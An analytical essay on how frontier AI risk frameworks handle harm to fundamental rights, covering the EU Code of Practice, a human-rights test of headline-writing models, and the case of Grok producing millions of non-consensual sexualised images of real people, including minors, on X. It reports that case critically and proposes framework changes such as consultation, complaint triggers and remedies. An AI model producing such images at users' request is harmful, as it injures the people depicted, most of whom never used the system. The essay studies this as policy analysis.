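The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest thing to a rights assessment for model developers. Companies may use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

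The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter. It gives signatories two routes for identifying systemic risks, and they must follow both. On the first, they always include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

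The developer also has to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It compiles a list, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to public mental health, and considers past incidents, evidence from use of the model, and information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

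This second route is much broader than a test for dangerous abilities. Possible sources of risk include discriminatory bias, made-up answers, unreliable performance and the number of people who use a model. A chatbot that overlooks heart attacks could be added to the list because of its mistakes.

It is harder for a risk to stay on the list, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Bias in home-care decisions could spread through 500 cities, so it might meet the last condition. But much older and weaker software has also discriminated, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier models. OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes many familiar harms for a similar reason.

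If a rights risk qualifies, the Code requires more than Article 27 does. The developer must write scenarios for the risk, estimate its probability and severity, and explain what level it would accept. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. As in the voluntary frameworks, the developer proposes the criteria, but under the Code it has to justify them to a regulator.

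The Code also mentions the people affected when it suggests interviews with lay people, community consultations and research on vulnerable groups as ways to gather evidence. All three are optional, listed with web searches and literature reviews, so a developer can follow the Code without using any of them.

### What signatories have done with the second route

There is little public evidence that the second route has led developers to add fundamental rights to the dangers they track. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's requirements. According to its summary, the frameworks cover various combinations of weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and loss of control, and Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, but none has a category for fundamental rights. Google DeepMind said it chose its domains based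 on early research but described no formal method for choosing them, and xAI described no formal process for identifying risks.

Those documents are limited evidence, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions predate the final Code of July 2025. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 is stronger evidence, because the company wrote it partly for the European rules, and its four categories match the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI may have looked for other risks and concluded that none met the conditions, or it may not have looked very hard. The AI Office is better placed than the public to know which, because signatories explain their risk assessments in reports to it.

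Adding the words "fundamental rights" to a framework does not ensure that it counts harm to a few people. A framework text that METR (2025) published includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but only for "large-scale harm". Under that definition, harm to the four people who need night care would count only if somebody noticed that the same thing was happening in other cities.

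### A human rights test for language models

Raman and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to test models directly for human rights risks. Their method, published in October 2025, has three stages. The evaluator first picks a setting and a task where a model's output could affect someone's rights, giving priority to tasks that are common, reach many people or affect vulnerable groups. Next, the evaluator designs measurements, using the rate of bad outputs as a proxy for likelihood, a grade of how bad the outputs are as a proxy for scale, and differences between social groups as a proxy for scope. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results for each right and considers remediability, which the measurements omit because it depends on whoever uses the model.

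Raman and colleagues ran a trial on political headlines because newsrooms already used language models to draft them. They collected articles from 14 news outlets about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models wrote headlines for the articles: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Twelve versions of the instructions varied the style, the purpose and whether the prompt asked for wording such as "clear, unbiased". Raman and Chabot labelled 120 of the headlines by hand. A keyword method then classified the full set and agreed with their labels about 79% of the time.

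The test for the right of access to information was whether a headline corrected the falsehood. Of the headlines, 53.3% did so explicitly, 28.2% by implication (for instance by calling the claim "debunked"), and 18.5% not at all. Claude had the lowest failure rate at 13.8% and Llama the highest at 24.8%. But of the headlines that failed to correct the claim, 72.8% of Claude's mentioned Haitians, compared with 51.9% of GPT-4o's. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude made the harm less likely but concentrated it more on the group under attack.

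That conclusion needs some care, because a Haitian family in Springfield might have been no worse off with Claude than with GPT-4o. About 10% of Claude's headlines (0.138 × 0.728) both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned Haitians. GPT-4o's failure rate was between Claude's and Llama's, so the equivalent share of its headlines was between 7% and 13%. Some of the failures were also mild. One such headline reported that a mayor was managing a growing Haitian population "Amid Springfield Controversy", without repeating the claim about pets.

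The study assessed freedom of thought by checking whether a model shifted the political slant of the original headline. The models significantly exaggerated the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini exaggerated it most often, at 5.76%. All the models mentioned ethnicity more often than the journalists had.

| Right | Scale | Scope | Likelihood | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
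| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium | Limited |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High | Limited |

These final ratings depend heavily on judgement, even after the measuring. Raman and colleagues rate the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly changed the slant in only about 3% of cases. They give weight to the frequent mentions of ethnicity, which may influence readers, but the study didn't test this on readers. They acknowledge that turning rights into numbers can hide harms that are hard to count, and that a company could use the method for public relations.

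The models tested are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The trial is still useful because it shows that people outside the companies can compare models on a harm far below the severity threshold of any frontier framework.

### Whether a developer can foresee the context of use

Developers of general-purpose models can reasonably object, as they can with ISO impact assessments, that they don't know the context of use. Raman and colleagues largely agree, describing human rights risks as arising from a social and technical setting rather than from a model alone. They warn that their measurements would need substantial changes before being used in healthcare or law. An uncorrected falsehood about tax policy, for example, may do much less damage than one about a vulnerable minority.

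The objection is weak for a developer's own products. The company behind the chatbot that misled the man with chest pain runs the service, so it knows that people ask the chatbot about their health.

Developers also make predictions about unfamiliar contexts when they write threat models for weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the education and resources of attackers they have never met, who would try to hide from them. Both companies can learn far more about the hospitals, banks and software companies that sign contracts with them. The comparison is imperfect because a nerve agent kills in much the same way everywhere, while the effect of a bad care decision depends on local law, staff and family. A developer couldn't study every such setting, but it could study a few tasks that many customers share and that can do serious harm, as Raman and colleagues suggest.

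The four factors in their method also suggest how a developer and a deployer could share the work.

| Factor | What the developer can find out | What the deployer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How often the model makes an error in a common task | How often its own staff catch the error |
| Scale | What the error usually leads to | How much a particular resident depends on the decision |
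| Scope | Error rates for different groups, and how many customers use the model for the task | Which groups the service reaches |
| Remediability | Whether it can correct the model for everybody | Whether an appeal would come in time |

A developer couldn't produce a full rights assessment by completing only its own column, because it couldn't know that appeals in one city take 26 weeks. If the city tried to complete both columns, it would have to test a model it didn't build, perhaps with one data analyst and a few hundred past cases. Those tests would probably miss the night-care error if the model made it once in 3,000 decisions.

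## Rewriting a framework around the people affected

A developer that runs its own service has little excuse for not knowing how people will use its model. This applied to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users in public on X, the social network Musk also owns. On 29 December 2025, X users gained a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. They could ask Grok to remove a person's clothes, or put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. From 9 January only paying users could do this, and technical restrictions on undressing people followed on 14 January.

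The harm fell on the people in the photographs, many of whom had never asked Grok for anything.

### The scale of the harm

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the first 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), which implies about three million across all 4.6 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

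The New York Times (2026) reached a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images posted in nine days. The newspaper used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand, according to The Nightly's *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

Neither figure is a count of victims, because one person may appear in dozens of images. The Center also did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The best evidence on consent is a much smaller study, in which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of the posts were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some users made these requests in replies to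 women who had posted pictures of themselves.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026), and the British communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. The EU opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) also reported that 35 US attorneys general demanded further action from xAI. Ireland's privacy regulator began an inquiry in February, according to Chan's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (2026).

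The investigations have moved much more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, records no findings against X. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom is not investigating xAI, because the law limits its power over images that a standalone chatbot creates. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok.

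### What xAI's framework covered

xAI (2025) updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December, the day after the editing feature appeared. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and xAI set a numerical limit for each. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of lying under pressure. xAI's account of malicious use concentrates on weapons, mass violence and attacks on infrastructure, and doesn't mention sexual images. Its models were supposed to refuse clearly criminal requests that could severely harm others, which could have covered images of children, but xAI set no limit on how often this rule could fail.

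xAI also presented Grok's public setting as an advantage. It wrote that it monitors public exchanges with Grok on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to the kinds of risk in the framework. The sexual images appeared in exactly those public exchanges, yet 11 days passed before the first restriction. Monitoring protects people only if somebody is looking for the harm they suffer and has the authority to stop it.

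A new version of xAI's risk framework took effect in June 2026. It now uses the four specified risks from the EU Code of Practice and acknowledges that harm can affect fundamental rights (xAI, 2026). It lists community consultations and research on vulnerable groups as possible methods, and a serious incident may prompt a new evaluation. Sexual images still have no category of their own, although xAI may add other risks.

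X had a separate duty to assess risks under the Digital Services Act. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle believes that safeguards were left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, the developer's commercial interest conflicted with the interests of the people affected.

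### The European ban

The European Parliament began pressing for a ban in mid-January (Eunews, 2026). The European Commission was reluctant at first. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's view that existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act, already did enough. But that act governs platforms and search engines, and Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that an independent "nudification" app may fall outside it.

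Legislators put the ban in the Omnibus, the same law that postponed Article 27. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), prohibits AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

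- it intends the system to produce such material;
- the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse.

A person or organisation using the system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Unlike a severity bar, it requires no minimum number of victims. But it does not cover realistic, partly nude images in which intimate parts are not visible. Many of the three million Grok images put people in bikinis and might have been lawful under this rule, even if the women in them had objected.

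Enforcement has only begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible in the EU. For an AI system built into a very large platform, the law starts from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X left Grok out of its reports under that Act, although the EU's AI Office can also conduct its own investigation.

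### Three assessments of the same harm

The Grok images hardly count under California's severity threshold. They killed nobody and destroyed no property. A court might count lasting psychological harm as serious injury, and more than 50 people might then meet that definition. But the harm would also have to come from a single incident and meet one of the law's three conditions, none of which fits a chatbot that edits photographs when users ask.

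An ISO/IEC 42001-style impact assessment should have found the problem. Assessors would have started with the setting, a public chatbot that anyone could ask to alter a stranger's photograph, and considered how ordinary users might foreseeably misuse it. xAI says it refers to this standard, but even a certified company could have recorded the harm and accepted it. X's "low risk" rating shows how little an assessment achieves when the company sets its own criteria and rates itself leniently.

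The UN severity test and likelihood together give the fullest picture. The images rate high on scale because EU legislators, for example, regard them as sexual violence that can cause lasting psychological harm. They rate high on scope because there are so many of them. The harm can only be partly remedied, since a platform can delete an image but cannot recall the copies people have saved. Likelihood was also high, since abuse was close to certain once the feature was public.

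The scores below, from 1 to 4, are invented to show how the choice of method changes the ranking. For scale, 1 is a small loss and 4 is death. For scope, 1 is fewer than 100 people and 4 is at least 10 million. For remediability, 1 means the harm can be almost fully remedied and 4 means it can't be remedied at all. For likelihood, 1 is a chance of less than 1 in 100 a year and 4 is near certainty.

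| Harm | Scale | Scope | Remediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that kills 10 million people | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| An autonomous cyberattack that costs companies $2 billion in property losses but injures nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sexual images of 300,000 real people | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Frauds that cost 3 million people $300 each | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prescribe a formula, so the second method below, which multiplies scale by likelihood, is one that a company might choose. The last method ranks by severity and keeps likelihood separate.

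| Harm | California's bar | Scale × likelihood | Severity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Counts | Joint second (4) | First |
| Cyberattack | Counts | Joint second (4) | Third or fourth |
| Sexual images | Doesn't count | First (12) | Second |
| Frauds | Doesn't count | Joint second (4) | Third or fourth |

Multiplication fixes the result for the sexual images, but it absurdly gives the pandemic the same score as a $300 fraud, because a scale that stops at 4 cannot show the difference between one death and 10 million.

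Ranking by severity keeps the pandemic first and puts the images second, however one weighs the three factors. The pandemic scores highest on all three, and the images score at least as high as the cyberattack and the frauds on each. The images would stay second even if an assessor lowered their scale score from 3 to 2. Only the order of the cyberattack and the frauds depends on the weights. Images of children would probably score higher still in a separate row, and assessors should give them one because a combined row can hide the worst part of the harm.

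### Seven changes to a framework

A developer could keep its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks and add the following clauses. The numbers are examples, and real limits would need evidence and public argument.

| Change | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Name the groups at risk | For each feature, the company lists the groups it may harm, including people who never use it. |
| Count harm across incidents | The company adds up harms with a common cause over 12 months, across all versions and products. |
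| Limit what each group may bear | The company publishes a limit for each group and doesn't release a feature that it expects to exceed one. |
| Forbid offsetting | Benefits to other people cannot justify exceeding a group's limit. |
| Consult before release | Representatives of each group see the plans and test results 30 days before the decision, and the company publishes its replies. |
| Act on complaints and incidents | After 50 credible complaints in 24 hours, the company switches the feature off while it investigates. |
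| Provide remedy | Anyone can report harm without an account. The company removes copies and pays compensation if it broke its own rules. |

### Naming groups and adding up harm

For an image editor, the list would include women, children, people in public life and anyone whose former partner has photographs of them. Good evidence supports treating women separately. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page, cites research that found sexual deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Testers would then have to check whether the safeguards work for each group. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts overall but failed for pictures of teenage girls would no longer pass.

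Drawing up the list of affected groups might take a few people a week. The easiest way to cheat is to name only "the public". Parliament's president said that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 of its members, mainly women, as The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reported. Those 60 are one in 12 of the Parliament's 720 members but only about one in 7.5 million EU residents, so the risk would look negligible if averaged over the public. A framework should therefore require a separate entry for any group that evidence shows is at much higher risk than average.

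If a framework added up harm across incidents, three million separate images would count as one problem with one cause. A company would also have to count last year's victims when deciding whether to release this year's version. To do this, it would have to keep and link complaint records, which is a burden because the records contain intimate images and need strong protection.

Developers could keep harms out of the total by renaming a model or moving a feature to another product. Vergnolle found that X's owner offers Grok in three variants and argues that each is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in X's risk reports. The total therefore has to cover the underlying model under any name and in any product, across companies under common ownership.

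### A limit that other people's benefits cannot buy back

Suppose a company expects users of a new image editor to make two million attempts a month to undress adults, and limits successful attempts to 100 a month. The safeguards may then fail at most once in 20,000 attempts. If testers find that they fail once in 200, the company should expect 10,000 images a month, which exceeds the limit. The company could still release the rest of the model, or an editor that refuses photographs of real people.

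A limit on the share of harmful requests a model fulfills would protect people much less without a limit on the total number. If xAI had applied its 1-in-20 limit for biology questions to undressing requests, 5,000 requests an hour would have produced up to 250 images an hour, or 6,000 a day. That number of requests is plausible, since Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that people used Grok to undress others thousands of times an hour at the peak.

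Testing to this standard is fairly cheap. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000, testers need about 60,000 varied attempts without a failure. At ten cents each, the attempts cost $6,000, plus the cost of staff to design and check them. Testing for sexual images of children needs special care, because producing them is usually a crime even in a test. The EU law recognises such testing as legitimate where national law provides a defence.

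The larger drawback is that stricter filters also block harmless requests. If users make 50 million ordinary edits a month and the filter wrongly blocks 1%, then 500,000 edits fail, including pictures for swimwear shops and medical leaflets. The company could also cheat by choosing easy test requests or forecasting too few attempts. If it forecast 20,000 attempts instead of two million, the failing editor would appear to produce exactly 100 images a month and would pass. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with real figures soon after release.

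Every imperfect filter lets some abuse through, and publishing a limit lets people argue for a lower one. A limit of 100 is still uncomfortable, and some people will object that it permits the abuse of 100 people a month. Any image of a child should lead the company to stop and investigate, whatever the total.

The rule against offsetting matters when a feature is popular. Without it, the company could argue that enjoyment for 20 million users outweighs harm to 10,000 women. The rule excludes that argument once the expected harm exceeds the limit. Below the limit, the company may still weigh benefits against harms, because a ban on all offsetting would stop almost every release.

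This rule would have the largest downside of the seven, because it can block a product with a large net benefit. In the earlier example of ten developers, people without access to the models bore 50 expected deaths a year. If their limit were 20, the developers together would have to cut the risk or extend the medical benefits to them, even though the models' net effect is positive. Developers might try to get round the rule by claiming that the benefits reach the same group, for instance because women also use the image editor. But a woman who uses the editor has not agreed to let strangers undress her in photographs, so only benefits that reduce the same harm, or that the people at risk accept in exchange, should count.

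### Consulting people before release

Organisations that support victims of image abuse could have examined both what Grok could do and how X would deploy the feature. One obvious danger was that a stranger could ask Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, and the edited image would appear under her own post, where her friends and colleagues would see it. Someone testing only the model might easily miss that. The company could have responded by letting only the person in a photograph ask for edits, or by keeping the results private.

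Consultation could delay a release by a month and add perhaps $100,000 in fees for the organisations, which often have few staff. It could also lead to leaks. The company could offer early access under a confidentiality agreement, as long as it expires at release and leaves the organisations free to criticise the result.

A company that wanted approval without advice would choose friendly organisations, consult them after the decision, or give them too little information. Optional wording like that in xAI's current framework would let the company skip consultation altogether. The published replies are the best protection against this, because they would let anyone see later if the company had gone ahead despite being warned of a danger.

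### Complaints, incidents and remedy

A complaint trigger would mainly change the decision to keep a feature available. If the three million images were made at a steady rate over the 11 days, about 270,000 a day, the company would have prevented nearly 2.5 million of them by switching the feature off after two days. Restricting the feature to paying users, the first response in January, does much less for the people in the photographs, because it reduces the number of abusers but leaves each remaining one just as able to do harm.

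False alarms would be the main drawback. Fifty people who disliked a feature could coordinate complaints against it, or a competitor could organise the complaints. The company would need reviewers on duty at all hours to check quickly whether the complaints describe real outputs. If they don't, it could restore the feature within hours.

A developer could weaken the trigger by hiding the complaint form, rejecting most reports as not credible, or keeping outsiders from collecting their own evidence. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses X of blocking research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the platform. Independent incident databases would help because the company wouldn't control all the data. The OECD's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), summarises the case but was published on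 23 January, after the restrictions, so such a database is too slow for an emergency, though useful for the next release decision.

The company has to have remedies in place before release, because victims need them from the first day. It would have to show that a person without an account can report an image, that staff can remove it within hours, and that software can find identical copies. Setting aside $500 for each of 300,000 victims would require $150 million. Extra months of work on the safeguards would cost much less, so the duty to compensate would also influence the design.

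A company could cheat by making claims humiliating or risky, for example by demanding further intimate photographs as proof of identity or by offering $50 in return for a promise not to sue. A framework should rule out both. The EU ban leaves remedies under national law in place, and the Commission says people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so a company's scheme would add to those rights.

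### Would this distract from catastrophes?

The most serious objection, and the one behind OpenAI's high bar, is that visible complaints could crowd out work on a pandemic that hasn't happened. If a developer adopted all seven changes, its best biosecurity researchers might end up answering emails about image filters. The severity ranking still puts the pandemic first, but it doesn't reserve researchers' time for that work.

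Separate staff and budgets would help. The skills hardly overlap, since a virologist is of little use in designing a complaints form, and the company could forbid moving money from catastrophic risks to pay for the new work. This makes the objection manageable for large developers. It is stronger for a company with a safety team of two or three people, which could not do either job properly, but such a company is understaffed whichever harms it chooses. Nor does a narrow framework guarantee strong safety work. xAI's framework concentrated on catastrophes, yet in July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The index measures many things, so this doesn't prove that the narrow focus caused the poor result.

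### Harms that depend on how people use a model

Another objection is that users made these images, and a developer can't answer for everything people do with a general tool. The EU ban already divides responsibility reasonably. It holds users responsible for what they set out to do, and providers for foreseeable, reproducible results that reasonable safeguards could prevent. It also takes account of how a provider releases its system, including open release, after which the provider can no longer filter requests or close accounts.

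The seven changes therefore work best for harms from products the developer runs itself, such as an image editor or a medical chatbot, because it can see the requests and change the product. They are a poor fit for home-care decisions in 500 cities, where the harm depends on local staff, appeals and budgets. The developer can neither see nor control that harm, so it could not credibly promise to limit it. It could name the affected groups, publish error rates and collect incident reports, while the cities set the limits and provide the remedy.

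### Who can speak for the public and for future people?

Representation remains the weakest part of the proposal. Women don't all want the same rules for an image editor. An artist who works with consenting nude models may want fewer restrictions, while a woman whose former partner stalks her may want the whole feature removed. An organisation that speaks for victims may never have asked most of them what they want. Representation is harder still for a pandemic, where everyone is at risk, and hardest for people who are not yet born.

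A company could consult organisations for detailed knowledge, invite a randomly chosen panel of citizens to discuss the limits, and pay an independent advocate to argue for future people. None of these methods would have a democratic mandate. For dangers to whole populations, elected governments have a better claim to set the limit, although future people can't vote for them. Companies should therefore treat consultation as a source of information and objections, not as consent. The published limit also protects people who weren't consulted, which is one reason to have both a limit and consultation.

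### Slower release of useful systems

Delay can lead to deaths. If a medical model would save 500 people a year, delaying its release for a 30-day consultation would lead to about 41 more deaths. A framework that ignored such deaths would leave out some of the people affected, which is the mistake it was meant to correct.

But a company can often delay a feature without delaying the model. Disabling Grok's ability to create undressed images of strangers would not have stopped anyone from asking it about chest pain. Companies can also consult the people affected while they are already training and testing. When the same ability creates both the benefit and the danger, the conflict is real, and the framework could allow a faster, closely monitored release to the patients who stand to gain. That exception would attract abuse, since almost any company can describe its product as urgent. A company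 should therefore have to name who the delay would harm and give evidence, just as it would for those the release would harm.

### One wider framework or two linked documents

A company could write all this into its existing framework. It would then have one list of harms and one release decision, and no harm would be left without a team responsible for it. But thresholds for biological weapons should change rarely, while rules for image editors may need revision every few months. Frequent revisions would make it harder to notice when a company weakened a rule about catastrophes. A framework that covered more harms would also expose the company to more penalties under SB 53, so it might weaken all its promises.

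Using two separate documents avoids these problems, and some companies already divide the work. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves less capable models to the company's broader AI governance programme. But such a division can fail, as it did with Grok. xAI's framework dealt with weapons and loss of control, and X's risk reports dealt with the platform, but neither covered the sexual images Grok made on X.

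| | One wider framework | Two linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between harms | Less likely | Likely unless every harm has an owner |
| Attention to catastrophes | Competes with daily complaints | Easier to protect with separate staff |
| Revision | Slow, or too frequent for the catastrophic thresholds | Each at its own pace |
| Power to stop a release | Clear | Only if both documents have it |

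On balance, two linked documents seem better for a large developer, on two conditions. First, the catastrophe team must refer every harm it sets aside to a named person responsible for the other document, who must either accept it or explain publicly why it belongs in neither. Second, a release must require approval under both documents, so that a model that passes every test for biological weapons can still be delayed if its image editor produces fake nude images of real people without their consent.
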